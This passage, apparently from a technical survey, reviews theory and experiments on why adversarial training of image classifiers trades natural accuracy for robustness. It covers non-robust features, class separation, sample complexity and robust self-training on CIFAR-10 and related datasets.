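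The theorem concerns the whole distribution, so more data would not help, and even the Bayes classifier fails under attack. But the construction explains only the loss of natural accuracy, not the gap between natural and robust accuracy. Its best robust classifier loses about 5 points of natural accuracy and has no robustness gap. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that a linear classifier trained on the worst-case loss reaches the same result, with natural and robust accuracy both equal to *p*. CIFAR-10 networks lose natural accuracy too, but they also have an average robustness gap of 34 points.

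The trade-off also depends on the budget, since the classifier that averages the weak features keeps 97.7% robust accuracy at ε = 0.01. The construction therefore describes images only if they contain many weak predictive features that the usual budgets can reverse, and if the features that the attack cannot reverse predict the label less well.

Tsipras and colleagues looked for this pattern in linear classifiers that distinguish the digits 5 and 7 on MNIST. Normal training gave weight even to pixels with almost no correlation with the label, while adversarial training gave none to pixels below a threshold set by ε. The pattern is more trustworthy than the published accuracies, which include a robust test accuracy of 74.65% and a natural one of 70.05%, because robust accuracy cannot exceed natural accuracy on the same images. On CIFAR-10, natural accuracy fell from 92.2% with normal training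 to 89.6%, 86.5% and 79.6% with training budgets of 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. This fits the construction, since a larger budget can reverse more features, but it would also fit a network that could not learn the harder task well.

### Predictive features that people don't see

In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues tested more directly whether images contain such features. They define a feature as any function *f* that turns an image *x* into a number, scaled to mean 0 and variance 1. With two classes, a feature is useful if it correlates with the label *y*, meaning that the average of *y f*(*x*) is positive. It is robust if the average stays positive when an attacker picks the worst allowed change to each image. A useful feature that fails this second condition is non-robust, like the weak features above.

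Their main experiment built a training set in which only non-robust features could teach a network anything about the correct classes.

1. Take a training image, say of a deer, and choose another class at random, say truck.
2. Change the image slightly until a normally trained network labels it "truck".
3. Put the changed image into a new training set with the label "truck".

To a person, the new set looks like ordinary photographs with mostly wrong labels. Ilyas and colleagues trained a new network on this set in the normal way, then tested the network on unaltered images with correct labels.

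| Training set | CIFAR-10 | Restricted ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original images and labels | 95.3% | 96.6% |
| Changed images, random new labels | 63.3% | 87.9% |
| Changed images, new label fixed by the old class | 43.7% | 64.4% |

Restricted ImageNet groups some of ImageNet's animal photographs into a few broad classes. Guessing would give about 10% accuracy on CIFAR-10. The small changes might also carry a little visible information about the new class, and Ilyas and colleagues acknowledge that Gabriel Goh measured some of this leakage with random labels. The last row answers this objection because every deer there gets the same new label, so a network that relied on visible content would learn to call deer trucks and fail on the test set. The network still labelled 43.7% of test images correctly.

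In a second experiment, Ilyas and colleagues built a training set that contained mainly the features used by an adversarially trained network. For each original training image, they started from an unrelated image and altered it until the network's last internal layer responded to it as it did to the original. A new network trained normally on this set had good natural accuracy and considerable robustness. When they built the set using a normally trained network instead, the new network was accurate but had almost no robustness.

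They also derived how adversarial training discounts fragile features when each class follows a normal distribution. Under an ℓ2 attack, in a slightly simplified version of the problem, the trained model treats a feature of variance σ² as though its variance were

$$\sigma_r^2 = \frac{\sigma^2}{2} + \frac{1}{\lambda} + \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2}{\lambda} + \frac{\sigma^4}{4}}$$

where λ falls as the budget grows. Suppose one feature has mean *y* and standard deviation 1, and another has mean 0.1*y* and standard deviation 0.1. The two are equally informative, but the second is much easier to reverse. At λ = 10 the model treats their variances as 1.19 and 0.137. The weight on the second feature falls almost 14-fold, while the weight on the first hardly changes, and natural accuracy falls from 92.1% to 86.1%.

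The relabelling experiments establish the first condition, that images contain features which predict the class of new images but which a small change can reverse. These features explain why normally trained networks fail almost completely under attack. They also give a reason for the accuracy drop, since adversarial training discourages networks from using them. The second condition remains open. Tsipras and colleagues assume in their construction that the robust feature is right only 95% of the time, and nobody has measured the corresponding limit for images. Ilyas and colleagues describe a distribution on which normal training produces a fragile classifier because of non-robust features, while adversarial training finds one that is perfectly accurate and perfectly robust.

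### Distances between classes

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argued that a perfectly accurate and robust classifier is possible for image data. Such a classifier exists if images of different classes lie more than 2ε apart. Yang and colleagues measured the distances between classes in the ℓ∞ norm on four datasets. The third column gives the smallest distance between two training images of different classes, and the fourth gives the smallest distance from a test image to a training image of another class.

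| Dataset | 2ε | Training to training | Test to training |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

Every distance exceeds 2ε. Yang and colleagues had to leave out a handful of images first, including duplicates that carried two different labels.

They then proved that separation is sufficient for an accurate and robust classifier to exist. Call a distribution *r*-separated if possible inputs from different classes are always at least 2*r* apart. The classifier in the proof assigns an input to the class with the nearest possible member. An unchanged input is at distance 0 from its own class and at least 2*r* from every other. A change smaller than *r* alters each of these distances by less than *r*, so the input's own class remains the closest. The classifier therefore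 has 100% natural and 100% robust accuracy, which means that with separated classes, neither the accuracy drop nor the robustness gap is unavoidable in principle. On CIFAR-10, if the smallest measured distance held for all possible images, an attack of size 0.031 would leave an image within 0.031 of its own class and at least 0.181 from any other.

A network might still be unable to represent this classifier. To check, Yang and colleagues trained ordinary architectures on data that included the test images. Accuracy under attack on the test set reached 99.98% on MNIST, 99.90% on SVHN and 99.99% on CIFAR-10. These networks can therefore represent a function that is accurate and robust on all the images in the datasets.

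### From samples to the distribution

The theorem depends on the distance between all possible images of different classes, but the measurements cover only collected images. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that any images of different classes that are close together are too rare to appear in the test sets, so high accuracy and robustness on those sets should be possible.

In one of their control experiments, they gave CIFAR-10 images random labels. The smallest distance between images with different labels fell to 0.125 within the training set and 0.098 between the test and training sets, both still above 0.062. A classifier that is perfectly accurate and robust on these images therefore exists, even though the labels are random. Yet no classifier could predict the random labels of new images better than by guessing. Separation in a sample shows that a robust and accurate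 classifier exists for that sample, but not that it will be accurate on other images.

The measure is also lenient. Two images are 0.212 apart in ℓ∞ if just one of their 3,072 values differs by 54 on the 0–255 scale, which is true of nearly any two photographs. Samples from the construction of Tsipras and colleagues would pass the same test. With 10,000 weak features and ε = 0.06, two inputs lie within 2ε of each other only if all 10,000 pairs of values nearly coincide, and the chance of that is less than one in 10^11,000. Any dataset anyone could draw from this distribution would look well separated, even though the trade-off is certain for the distribution. Yang and colleagues correctly point out that the distribution itself is not separated, because normally distributed features can take any value, but their measurements could not have shown this.

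So the data neither force the shortfall, as far as anyone has shown, nor demonstrably allow a perfect classifier.

### The argument from human vision

Humans appear to classify images robustly, so Nakkiran (2019), in *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity*, rejects the idea that robust classifiers don't exist. Tsipras and colleagues reply that people are less accurate than networks on some benchmarks, possibly because the networks also use brittle features that people don't respond to. They add that even if a perfect classifier exists, current networks may depend on such features for their accuracy and would lose some of it when trained not to use them.

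The reply is convincing about the accuracy drop. In the construction with *p* = 0.95, a person would correspond to the classifier that uses only the first feature, which is robust but has a natural accuracy 5 points below the best. Human robustness can't refute the construction unless people also match the most accurate fragile network on unaltered images.

The human example is more informative about the robustness gap. Someone who recognises a deer will almost always still recognise it after a change of 8/255, so a person's robustness gap should be close to zero. This evidence is indirect, because nobody can compute gradients through a person's visual system and run PGD on it. People also have years of other visual experience, so their example doesn't show that a network could learn the same classifier from 50,000 small photographs.

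### Smoothness and dropout

If a classifier that is both robust and accurate exists, something must prevent training from finding it. The function in the proof by Yang and colleagues changes by at most 1/*r* per unit of distance near the data, so they estimated how fast the outputs of trained networks change near test images. For each image, they used a search similar to PGD to look for the largest ratio of the total change in the outputs to the largest change in any pixel value. The table gives the average ratio on CIFAR-10, where a lower value means a smoother network. Accuracy under attack was measured with 10-step PGD at ε = 0.031.

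| Training | Average ratio | Natural accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 425.7 | 93.8% | 0.0% |
| Gradient regularisation | 28.5 | 80.7% | 21.3% |
| Madry | 26.2 | 83.5% | 43.5% |
| TRADES, β = 1 | 28.0 | 85.0% | 43.7% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.1 | 84.5% | 48.6% |
| Madry with dropout | 31.6 | 85.2% | 43.1% |
| TRADES, β = 6, with dropout | 8.1 | 84.7% | 52.3% |

The robust networks are all far smoother than the normally trained one, but smoothness alone isn't enough. Gradient regularisation, which penalises steep changes in the loss, gives about the same ratio as TRADES at β = 1 but half the accuracy under attack.

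Yang and colleagues put more emphasis on the gap between training and test accuracy. Their Madry network correctly classified 99.8% of unchanged training images and 93.5% of attacked ones, compared with 83.5% and 43.5% on the test set. The network was close to perfect on its training images, but separation in a sample implies only that a perfect classifier exists for the images in that sample.

They then added dropout, which switches off a random share of a network's units at each training step so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one. On SVHN, the accuracy of TRADES at β = 6 rose from 91.8% to 93.5% on unchanged images and from 58.1% to 63.2% under attack. On CIFAR-10, TRADES gained 0.2 points on unchanged images and 3.7 points under attack, but with Madry training, accuracy under attack fell slightly.

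Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off comes from current methods and is not inherent, but their experiments support only the weaker claim that training methods cause part of both gaps. With dropout, the CIFAR-10 TRADES network is still 9.2 points less accurate on unchanged images than a normally trained one and has a robustness gap of 32.4 points. Some of the improvement from dropout may also come from a weak baseline. Yang and colleagues used no weight decay, and Rice and colleagues reached 56.8% robust accuracy with Madry training and early stopping, though on a different network. Yang and colleagues also ran each setting only once.

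### When the model class is too simple

Nakkiran attributed the problem to the set of classifiers that training can choose from. In his first construction, each of *n* features equals the label *y* with probability 0.51 and −*y* with probability 0.49, independently of the others, and the attacker may change each feature by up to ε = 0.5. A linear classifier that adds up all the features is very accurate when *n* is large. With *n* = 40,000, the sum has a mean of 800*y* and a standard deviation of about 200, so its sign is almost always right. But the attacker can reverse that sign, because changing every feature by 0.5 shifts the sum by 20,000.

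A slightly more complex classifier avoids the problem by rounding each feature to +1 or −1 before adding, which undoes every change smaller than 1. Its robust accuracy therefore equals its natural accuracy, which approaches 100% as *n* grows. A linear classifier cannot be both accurate and robust. If it uses many features it is accurate but fragile, and if it uses only one it is right 51% of the time, with or without an attack.

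For classifiers that give each feature a weight of either 0 or 1, Nakkiran proved that

$$\text{robust error} + (\text{natural error})^{\gamma} \ge 1$$

where γ is a positive constant that depends on ε. If the classifier uses *k* features, its natural error is at least 0.49^*k*, because all *k* may be wrong at once. Its robust accuracy falls exponentially in *k*, because the true label needs an ever more improbable majority to survive the attack. Both quantities shrink exponentially, so a power of the first bounds the second. At ε = 0.5 the argument gives γ ≈ 0.16, which limits robust accuracy to about 48% when natural error is 1%. The true figure is near zero, since a 1% error requires more than 13,000 features. For linear classifiers with arbitrary weights, Nakkiran proved only that the robust error stays above some constant.

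This result produces both gaps among linear classifiers: accurate ones have a very large robustness gap, and robust ones lose nearly all their natural accuracy. In the larger class that includes rounding, both gaps disappear. The same data can therefore show a severe trade-off or none, depending on which classifiers training can produce.

Rounding is an easy fix, so Nakkiran gave a second construction in which robustness is much harder to obtain. The input contains a string of bits *z* and the label *g*(*z*), where *g* is a function that is extremely hard to compute. The attacker can erase *g*(*z*) from the input. A normal classifier reads the label from the input and makes no mistakes. A robust classifier has to compute *g*(*z*) from *z*, and any program that runs in less than exponential time does hardly better than guessing. A perfect robust classifier therefore exists, but it takes too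 long to run to be useful. Nakkiran considers a function this hard unlikely in nature and suggests that one too hard for neural networks of a given size would be more realistic.

Neural networks are much more expressive than linear classifiers, and the evidence that they are still too simple to be both accurate and robust is mixed. When Mądry and colleagues made a network ten times wider, a large part of the drop in natural accuracy disappeared, but accuracy under PGD rose by only 2 points. Size may not be the only constraint. *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (2020) describes synthetic data with some simple features and some more complex ones. Once the perturbation budget exceeds the margin of the simple features, a classifier has to use both kinds to be fully robust. Adversarial training of fully connected networks did not find such a classifier and instead produced trivial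 ones with 50% natural and 50% robust accuracy.

### How far the best robust boundary moves

Removing every restriction on the classifier leaves only what the data impose. In October 2026, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, proved a bound for this case. They consider two classes and allow any division of the input space into two regions. One division is the Bayes classifier, and another minimises robust error at budget ε. Within any bounded part of the space, the distance between the two satisfies

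$$d_H(A_\varepsilon, A_0) \;\le\; \begin{cases} C_0\sqrt{\varepsilon} & \text{if the Bayes boundary may have corners} \\ C_1\,\varepsilon & \text{if the Bayes boundary is smooth} \end{cases}$$

Here *A*₀ and *A*_ε are the regions that the two classifiers assign to the positive class. The Hausdorff distance *d*_H is the greatest distance from any point in either region to the other region.

The two rates come from balancing a shorter boundary against higher natural error. For small ε, robust error is roughly natural error plus ε times the length of the boundary, so shortening the boundary can lower robust error. Suppose the positive region is a disc of radius 1, and the densities of the two classes differ by an amount equal to the distance from its edge. Reducing the radius by *r* shortens the boundary by 2π*r*, which lowers the boundary term by 2πε*r*. It also misclassifies a thin ring, which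 raises natural error by about π*r*². The best choice is *r* = ε. At a sharp corner, cutting back the tip by *r* also lowers the boundary term by an amount proportional to ε*r*, but the tip is so small that natural error rises only in proportion to *r*³. The best *r* is then proportional to √ε. Morris and colleagues use these two examples, which rest on heuristic calculations, to argue that the rates can't be improved.

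The theorem requires the density of each class to be continuous and not to change too abruptly near the Bayes boundary. The difference between the densities must grow at least in proportion to the distance from that boundary. The total density must also be positive everywhere, which excludes the separated classes of Yang and colleagues, because those need an empty region between them. The two theorems therefore never apply to the same distribution. The new theorem also applies to an exact minimiser of robust error, not to a network trained on a surrogate loss, and its finite-sample version needs a number of samples that grows exponentially with the dimension.

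The theorem bounds how far the boundary moves, which limits the drop in natural accuracy only indirectly. Near the Bayes boundary the two labels are almost equally likely, so a classifier that places its boundary slightly wrong there makes few additional errors. Under the theorem's conditions, a shift of *t* adds natural error of at most order *t*² per unit of boundary. The robustness gap can still be large if many inputs lie within ε of the Bayes boundary, because an attacker can push them across the robust classifier's boundary even when it has hardly moved. The theorem doesn't limit how many such inputs there are.

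Morris and colleagues contrast their result with earlier work on simple classifiers, and they describe the theorem of Tsipras and colleagues as a statement about linear ones. That theorem covers all classifiers, as the proof above shows. The two results are still compatible, because the first feature in the older construction takes only the values +1 and −1 and so has no continuous density. In the smooth case, the bound also grows with *d*ε, because the constant *C*₁ is proportional to the number of dimensions *d*. With 10,000 weak features and ε = 0.06, *d*ε is 600, which would allow the robust boundary to be nowhere near the Bayes boundary. For CIFAR-10 at ε = 0.031, *d*ε is 95, while no two images can be more than 1 apart in the ℓ∞ norm. Unless the rest of the constant is below about 0.01, the bound would allow the boundary to be anywhere.

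## Does the gap come from having too little data?

Even if an accurate and robust classifier exists for images, training has to find it from a limited set of examples. Yang and colleagues' Madry network did far better on attacked training images than on attacked test images, which suggests a shortage of data. Such a shortage could help explain the robustness gap if robust accuracy takes more training images than natural accuracy. It could also help explain the accuracy drop if adversarial training on too few images lowers natural accuracy, even when every perturbed image has the correct label.

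### One sample or several

The sample complexity of a task is the number of training samples that a learner needs to reach a given accuracy. A survey, *It Is All About Data* (2023), defines the sample complexity gap as the difference between the number needed for robust accuracy and the number needed for the same level of natural accuracy. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, proved that this gap exists in a very simple case. The label *y* is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and the input is

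$$x = y\,\theta^* + \sigma g$$

where *g* is standard normal noise in *d* dimensions. The vector θ\* is unknown and has length √*d*, so its entries have a typical size of 1. The noise level σ can be as large as a small constant times *d*^(1/4).

A single labelled sample is enough for high natural accuracy if the learner uses *w* = *yx* as the weights of a linear classifier. For example, suppose *d* = 10,000, σ = 5, and every entry of θ\* is +1 or −1. Each entry of *w* has the right sign only 58% of the time, but the errors in the individual weights mostly cancel. The margin on a new input averages about 10,000 with a standard deviation of about 2,550, so natural accuracy exceeds 99.9%.

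The noise in *w* adds up under attack, because an attacker with an ℓ∞ budget of ε lowers every margin by ε‖*w*‖₁, and the noise raises ‖*w*‖₁ from 10,000 to about 40,700. At ε = 0.25, the attack removes about 10,200 from each margin, which is more than the average margin, so robust accuracy is only about 47%. Setting *w* to the average of *yx* over three samples reduces the noise enough to raise robust accuracy to 99.5%.

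In general, a number of samples proportional to ε²√*d* is enough for 99% robust accuracy when ε is between about *d*^(−1/4)/4 and 1/4. Schmidt and colleagues also proved that no learning algorithm of any kind can manage with many fewer. For some constant *c*,

$$n \le c\,\frac{\varepsilon^2\sqrt{d}}{\log d} \quad\Longrightarrow\quad \text{expected robust error} \ge \tfrac12\Big(1-\tfrac1d\Big)$$

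The proof uses the best estimate *z* of θ\* from the samples. Given only these samples, new positive inputs scatter around *z* and new negative ones around −*z*. When samples are few and noisy, every entry of *z* is close to zero. If every entry is within ε of zero, the attacker can subtract *z* from the positive inputs and add it to the negative ones, so the learner cannot distinguish the two classes.

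The number of samples required grows in proportion to √*d*, so quadrupling the number of features only doubles it. The theorem doesn't give this number for CIFAR-10, because its pixel values are not independent normal variables.

The gap also depends on the type of data. In a second model, every feature is +1 or −1 and agrees with its class pattern slightly more than half of the time. One sample is again enough for natural accuracy, and linear classifiers again need many more for robust accuracy. But rounding each feature to +1 or −1 before classifying, as in Nakkiran's construction, undoes any attack with ε below 1, so one sample is then enough for robust accuracy too. MNIST images are nearly black and white, and Schmidt and colleagues found that a fixed thresholding layer greatly reduced the number of training images needed for robustness. The layer made no significant difference on CIFAR-10.

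"Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data" (Schmidt et al., 2018) reports experiments with networks trained on random subsets of MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN. On all three datasets, reaching a given level of robust accuracy took many more training images than reaching the same level of natural accuracy. On SVHN, which has more than 600,000 training images, natural accuracy levelled off well before robust accuracy did as the training set grew.

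### When the classes are separated

The two normal distributions overlap, whereas Yang and colleagues found that image classes lie well apart. Bhattacharjee, Jha and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Sample Complexity of Robust Linear Classification on Separated Data*, therefore studied data that some linear classifier can classify with no robust errors. They show that for every learning algorithm, there is some such distribution in *d* dimensions on which its expected robust error after *n* samples is at least of order *d*/*n*. On the same data, the standard maximum-margin algorithm has an expected natural error of only order 1/*n*. In these distributions, perturbations can close the gap between the classes, so the learner can locate the robust boundary only from samples close to the margin.

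The extra data requirement disappears when the classes are separated by a margin that exceeds the budget by γ on each side. Another algorithm then achieves a robust error of order Δ²/(γ²*n*), where Δ is the diameter of the data, and this bound does not include the dimension. Large distances between classes in CIFAR-10 are not enough for the theorem to apply, because it requires a linear boundary with this margin, and linear classifiers do poorly on CIFAR-10.

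More complicated boundaries can require far more samples. In *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024), Prach and Lampert prove their "No Free Robustness" theorem. For any number of samples *n*, they construct a family of tasks in which a perfectly robust classifier exists and a perfectly accurate one is easy to learn, but every learning algorithm has an average robust accuracy below 51%.

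Each input has *d* features. The first *d* − 1 are random values of +1 or −1, and a rule φ assigns a label *y* to every combination of them. The last feature is δ*y*, where δ is a small number. A natural classifier needs only the last feature. A robust classifier can't use it, because an attacker with a budget of δ can set it to zero, so the classifier has to compute φ from the other features. Since φ is chosen at random from all possible rules, the labels of the combinations in the training set don't help predict the labels of the others.

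For *n* = 50,000, the size of the CIFAR-10 training set, the construction needs only 23 features. The first 22 have 4.2 million possible combinations, and the training set covers at most 1.2% of them, so average robust accuracy is at most 50.6%. The obstacle is a lack of data, rather than a lack of computing time as in Nakkiran's second construction. The theorem describes a worst case, because the labels of real images follow patterns that a random rule lacks.

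### What exponential rates mean for images

Prach and Lampert also prove an upper bound on the data required. If all *d* features lie between 0 and 1 and some classifier is perfectly robust at an ℓ∞ budget of δ, then 37⌈1/δ⌉^*d* samples are enough for 99% robust accuracy at half that budget. With that many samples, nearly every new input has a training point close by, and the learner can copy its label. For CIFAR-10 images and δ = 16/255, the bound is about 10^3,700 samples.

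The boundary theorem of Morris and colleagues, which limits how far the best robust boundary can move, has a similar condition when the learner has only finitely many samples:

$$n \gtrsim \varepsilon^{-Cd}, \qquad \tfrac32 < C < 3$$

At ε = 8/255 and *d* = 3,072, even *C* = 3/2 gives about 10^6,900 samples. *C* = 2 gives roughly the number needed to put a sample in every ball of radius ε². Morris and colleagues attribute the ε² to their method of proof and expect that balls of radius ε should be enough, but covering those would still take about 10^4,600 samples.

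The theorems show that both of these amounts of data are enough for robust image classification, but not that so much is needed. They guarantee nothing for a dataset of realistic size. They also assume that images could fill the whole space of pixel values. Prach and Lampert estimated how many dimensions CIFAR-10 images effectively occupy by measuring how the distance to the nearest training image shrinks as the training set grows. With *n* training images in *d*\* dimensions, this distance is proportional to *n*^(−1/*d*\*), and the measurements gave *d*\* ≈ 28. Doubling the dataset would therefore bring the nearest image only 2.4% closer. They calculated that reliable nearest-neighbour classification would take at least 10^31 images. Neural networks generalise much better than nearest-neighbour classifiers, so only experiments can show how much data they need.

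In Prach and Lampert's experiments, each doubling of the CIFAR-10 training set added about 5 points of robust accuracy. They kept the total computation constant by training for more epochs on smaller sets. Training longer on the same images helped much less. They used 1-Lipschitz networks, not Madry or TRADES models. The outputs of a 1-Lipschitz network can't change by more than its inputs do, which gives a provable lower bound on robust accuracy. The ℓ2 budget was also small, at 36/255. But as in adversarial training, the networks could fit the training images almost perfectly under perturbation and still did much worse on test images.

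Prach and Lampert also looked in CIFAR-10 for the kind of feature their theorem relies on. The 2,560 directions in which the images vary least contain only 2% of the variance, but a network trained normally on those directions alone reached 85% natural accuracy. A network given only the 16 directions of greatest variation fitted 99% of the training images but classified 43% of the test images correctly. When they combined these two sets and left out the directions in between, normal training reached 86% natural accuracy and robust training reached 35% certified robust accuracy, compared with 94% and 62% on complete images. CIFAR-10 therefore contains small features that generalise well but that an attacker can erase, as well as large features that are hard to generalise from.

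### Correct examples that raise natural error

These results concern robust accuracy and don't explain why adversarial training makes networks less accurate on unchanged images. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie et al., 2020) shows that this can happen even if the true function is perfectly accurate and robust, the model can represent it, and every added example has the correct label.

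They use linear regression without noise. The target for an input *x* is *x*·θ\*, and there are fewer training points than parameters, so many values of θ fit the data exactly. The learner picks the one with the smallest ℓ2 norm. Natural error is the average squared error on unchanged inputs. In the simplest case, where different features are uncorrelated with mean zero, it equals

$$\sum_i \lambda_i\,(\theta_i - \theta^*_i)^2$$

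where λᵢ is the variance of feature *i*.

Suppose θ\* = (1, 0, 1) and the only training point is (0, 0, 1), with target 1. The learner gets the third entry right and sets the other two to zero, because the training point doesn't constrain them. Its natural error is λ₁, because only the first entry is wrong. Suppose we then add the point (1, 1, 0). Its correct target is also 1, so it counts as a large perturbation that preserves the target. The learner must now satisfy θ₁ + θ₂ = 1, and the smallest solution is (0.5, 0.5). This halves the error in the first entry but makes the second, which was right, wrong by 0.5. The natural error becomes (λ₁ + λ₂)/4, which is higher than before whenever λ₂ exceeds 3λ₁. For λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10, it rises from 1 to 2.75.

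Their Theorem 1 gives the change for any number of points and features. Let Σ be the covariance matrix of the inputs, θ_std the fit to the original points, and θ_aug the fit after adding the extra ones. Then

$$\text{error}(\theta_{\text{std}}) - \text{error}(\theta_{\text{aug}}) = v^\top \Sigma v + 2\,w^\top \Sigma v$$

Here *v* is the part of θ\* that the extra points determine but the original points did not, and *w* is the part that remains undetermined. In the example, *v* = (0.5, 0.5) and *w* = (0.5, −0.5) in the first two directions. The term *v*ᵀΣ*v* is the benefit of learning *v* and can't be negative. Here it is 2.75 and the other term is −4.5, so the natural error rises by 1.75.

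The harm comes from the learner's inductive bias, its rule for choosing among solutions that fit the data equally well. The smallest-norm rule weights all directions equally, but natural error weights each direction by how much the inputs vary along it. If all variances are equal, the two measures agree, *w*ᵀΣ*v* is zero and correct extra points never raise natural error. In the example with λ₁ = λ₂ = 1, the added point cuts natural error from 1 to 0.5, so training on perturbed points can also improve natural accuracy when data are scarce.

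Raghunathan and colleagues illustrate the harmful case with a curve-fitting example. The true function is a staircase, and a few training points lie roughly along a straight line. A smooth curve fitted to those points is nearly straight and does well overall. Forcing the curve to be flat around each training point, as the staircase is, makes it bend and predict poorly where there are few points.

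This kind of harm disappears once the data determine every direction, because *w* is then zero. But in the constructions of Tsipras and colleagues and of Zhang and colleagues, the trade-off remains no matter how much data there is. Training on datasets of different sizes should therefore help distinguish the explanations.

### When more data widen the gap

More data don't always reduce the accuracy drop, even in theory. *More Data Can Expand the Generalization Gap* (Chen, Min and colleagues, 2020) and *The Curious Case of Adversarially Robust Models* (Min, Chen and Karbasi, 2020) study a linear classifier on normally distributed classes. The classifier maximises its average margin, with a cap on the size of each weight.

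Suppose a single feature *x* has mean *y* and standard deviation 2, and its weight is capped at 1 in size. Normal training sets the weight to +1 or −1, matching the sign of the average of *yx* over the training samples. Adversarial training does the same if that average is larger than ε in size. Otherwise it sets the weight to zero, because the attacker could reverse the average's sign. The table gives the expected weight for ε = 1.5. The true mean of *yx* is 1, so the expected weight also equals the average margin on unchanged inputs.

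| Training samples | Normal training | Adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.30 |
| 4 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
| 16 | 0.95 | 0.16 |
| 64 | 1.00 | 0.02 |

With few samples, the average often exceeds 1.5 by chance, so the classifier uses the feature. As the number of samples grows, the average approaches 1, and adversarial training reliably discards the feature, even though it is useful on unchanged inputs. Chen and colleagues prove that the difference between the two methods keeps growing with the number of samples whenever ε exceeds the mean of every feature.

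If ε is smaller than every mean, the difference grows and then shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. For a mean of 1, a standard deviation of 2 and ε = 0.9, it grows for at least the first 18 samples, and this stage becomes arbitrarily long as ε approaches the mean. Min and colleagues track the natural loss of the adversarially trained classifier itself. As the dataset grows, this loss falls steadily for small ε, but it falls, rises and falls again when ε is just below the mean.

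These results measure average margin instead of accuracy, and halving all the weights lowers the margin without changing any predictions. Min and colleagues proved a similar result for error counts, but in a two-dimensional problem that they describe as highly simplified. The case in which more data does permanent harm also requires an attacker who can reverse every feature. Raghunathan and colleagues object that such perturbations change the true answer, and the usual perturbation budgets for images are meant to prevent that. Even within those budgets, individual features of an image can be weaker than ε, and a larger training set might help a network identify and discard them.

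### The effect of training-set size on CIFAR-10

Raghunathan and colleagues compared normal and Madry training on CIFAR-10 training sets of different sizes. The drop in accuracy from Madry training shrank as the number of labelled images grew, as their explanation predicts. They suggest that the drop might disappear with unlimited data, but it could also level off above zero. The result is evidence against the gap widening with more data, at least for the dataset sizes and perturbation budgets they tested.

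They then tested whether additional unlabelled images would help. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues (2019) had used robust self-training to raise robust accuracy in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness*. The method works in three steps.

1. Train a network normally on the labelled images.
2. Use that network to label a large collection of unlabelled images.
3. Train a new network adversarially on both sets, with a loss on the unchanged images as well as on the perturbed ones.

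The normally trained network is not robust, but it only labels unchanged images, and it is accurate on those. Self-training also works in the Gaussian model of Schmidt and colleagues. A classifier trained on one labelled sample labels new inputs almost perfectly, and averaging many inputs with those labels gives a good estimate of θ\*. Carmon and colleagues proved that self-training in this model reaches high robust accuracy with no more labels than high natural accuracy needs, although it requires additional unlabelled inputs.

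For regression without noise, Raghunathan and colleagues proved a stronger guarantee. They assume unlimited unlabelled data, which reveal Σ exactly. Among all values of θ that fit the labelled points and give the same prediction for every allowed perturbation of an input, their version of the method picks the one whose predictions on unlabelled inputs are closest to those of θ_std. The result satisfies

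$$\text{natural error}(\theta_{\text{rst}}) \le \text{natural error}(\theta_{\text{std}}), \qquad \text{robust error}(\theta_{\text{rst}}) = \text{natural error}(\theta_{\text{rst}})$$

The equality holds because perturbations no longer change the predictions. The inequality follows from Pythagoras' theorem, with distances weighted by Σ. The true θ\* meets all the constraints, so moving from θ_std to the nearest point that meets them can't increase the distance to θ\*.

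In the three-dimensional example, suppose the allowed perturbation adds (1, 1, −1) to any input, which leaves every target unchanged. With λ₁ = 1 and λ₂ = 10, self-training minimises θ₁² + 10θ₂² subject to θ₁ + θ₂ = 1. The solution, about (0.91, 0.09), has a natural error of 0.09, compared with 1 for normal training and 2.75 for the smallest-norm fit to both points. Σ weights an error in the second direction ten times as heavily as one in the first, so self-training puts most of the correction into the first.

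Neural networks have no such guarantee. On CIFAR-10, Raghunathan and colleagues used 500,000 unlabelled images that Carmon and colleagues had selected from 80 Million Tiny Images, a collection of small web pictures. The perturbation budget was 8/255, and they measured robust accuracy with a 20-step PGD attack.

| Training | Extra images | Natural accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
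| Madry | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Normal self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Robust self-training with Madry | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
| Robust self-training with TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

The extra images raise natural accuracy by 4.5 points and robust accuracy by 12.7 points under Madry training, and by 5.7 and 7.7 points under TRADES. Both accuracies rise in each case, so the images have moved the whole trade-off curve.

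The 12.7 points probably overstate the effect on Madry training, because the baseline is the original 2017 result and Rice and colleagues gained about 8 points of robust accuracy from early stopping alone. Early stopping doesn't explain the gain in natural accuracy as readily. Carmon and colleagues provide separate evidence that the images themselves help. On SVHN, adding the dataset's own extra images without their labels raised robust accuracy by 4 to 10 points, within 1 point of the gain from adding them with labels.

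The loss on unchanged images matters too. A variant that only penalised changes in the output on the unlabelled images reached 56.5% robust accuracy but just 83.2% natural accuracy. When combined with Madry training, robust self-training improved natural accuracy about three times as much on small labelled sets as on large ones. For small perturbation budgets, it also gave higher natural accuracy than normal training at every dataset size.

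Training against perturbations other than small pixel changes may not lower natural accuracy. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained networks to withstand rotations of up to 30 degrees and small shifts, natural accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0% without extra images, and to 95.8% with robust self-training. The 0.4-point gain could be chance, but neither result shows a drop in accuracy. Rotated and shifted photographs resemble others that a camera might take, so training on them probably teaches a network about variation that also occurs among unchanged images.

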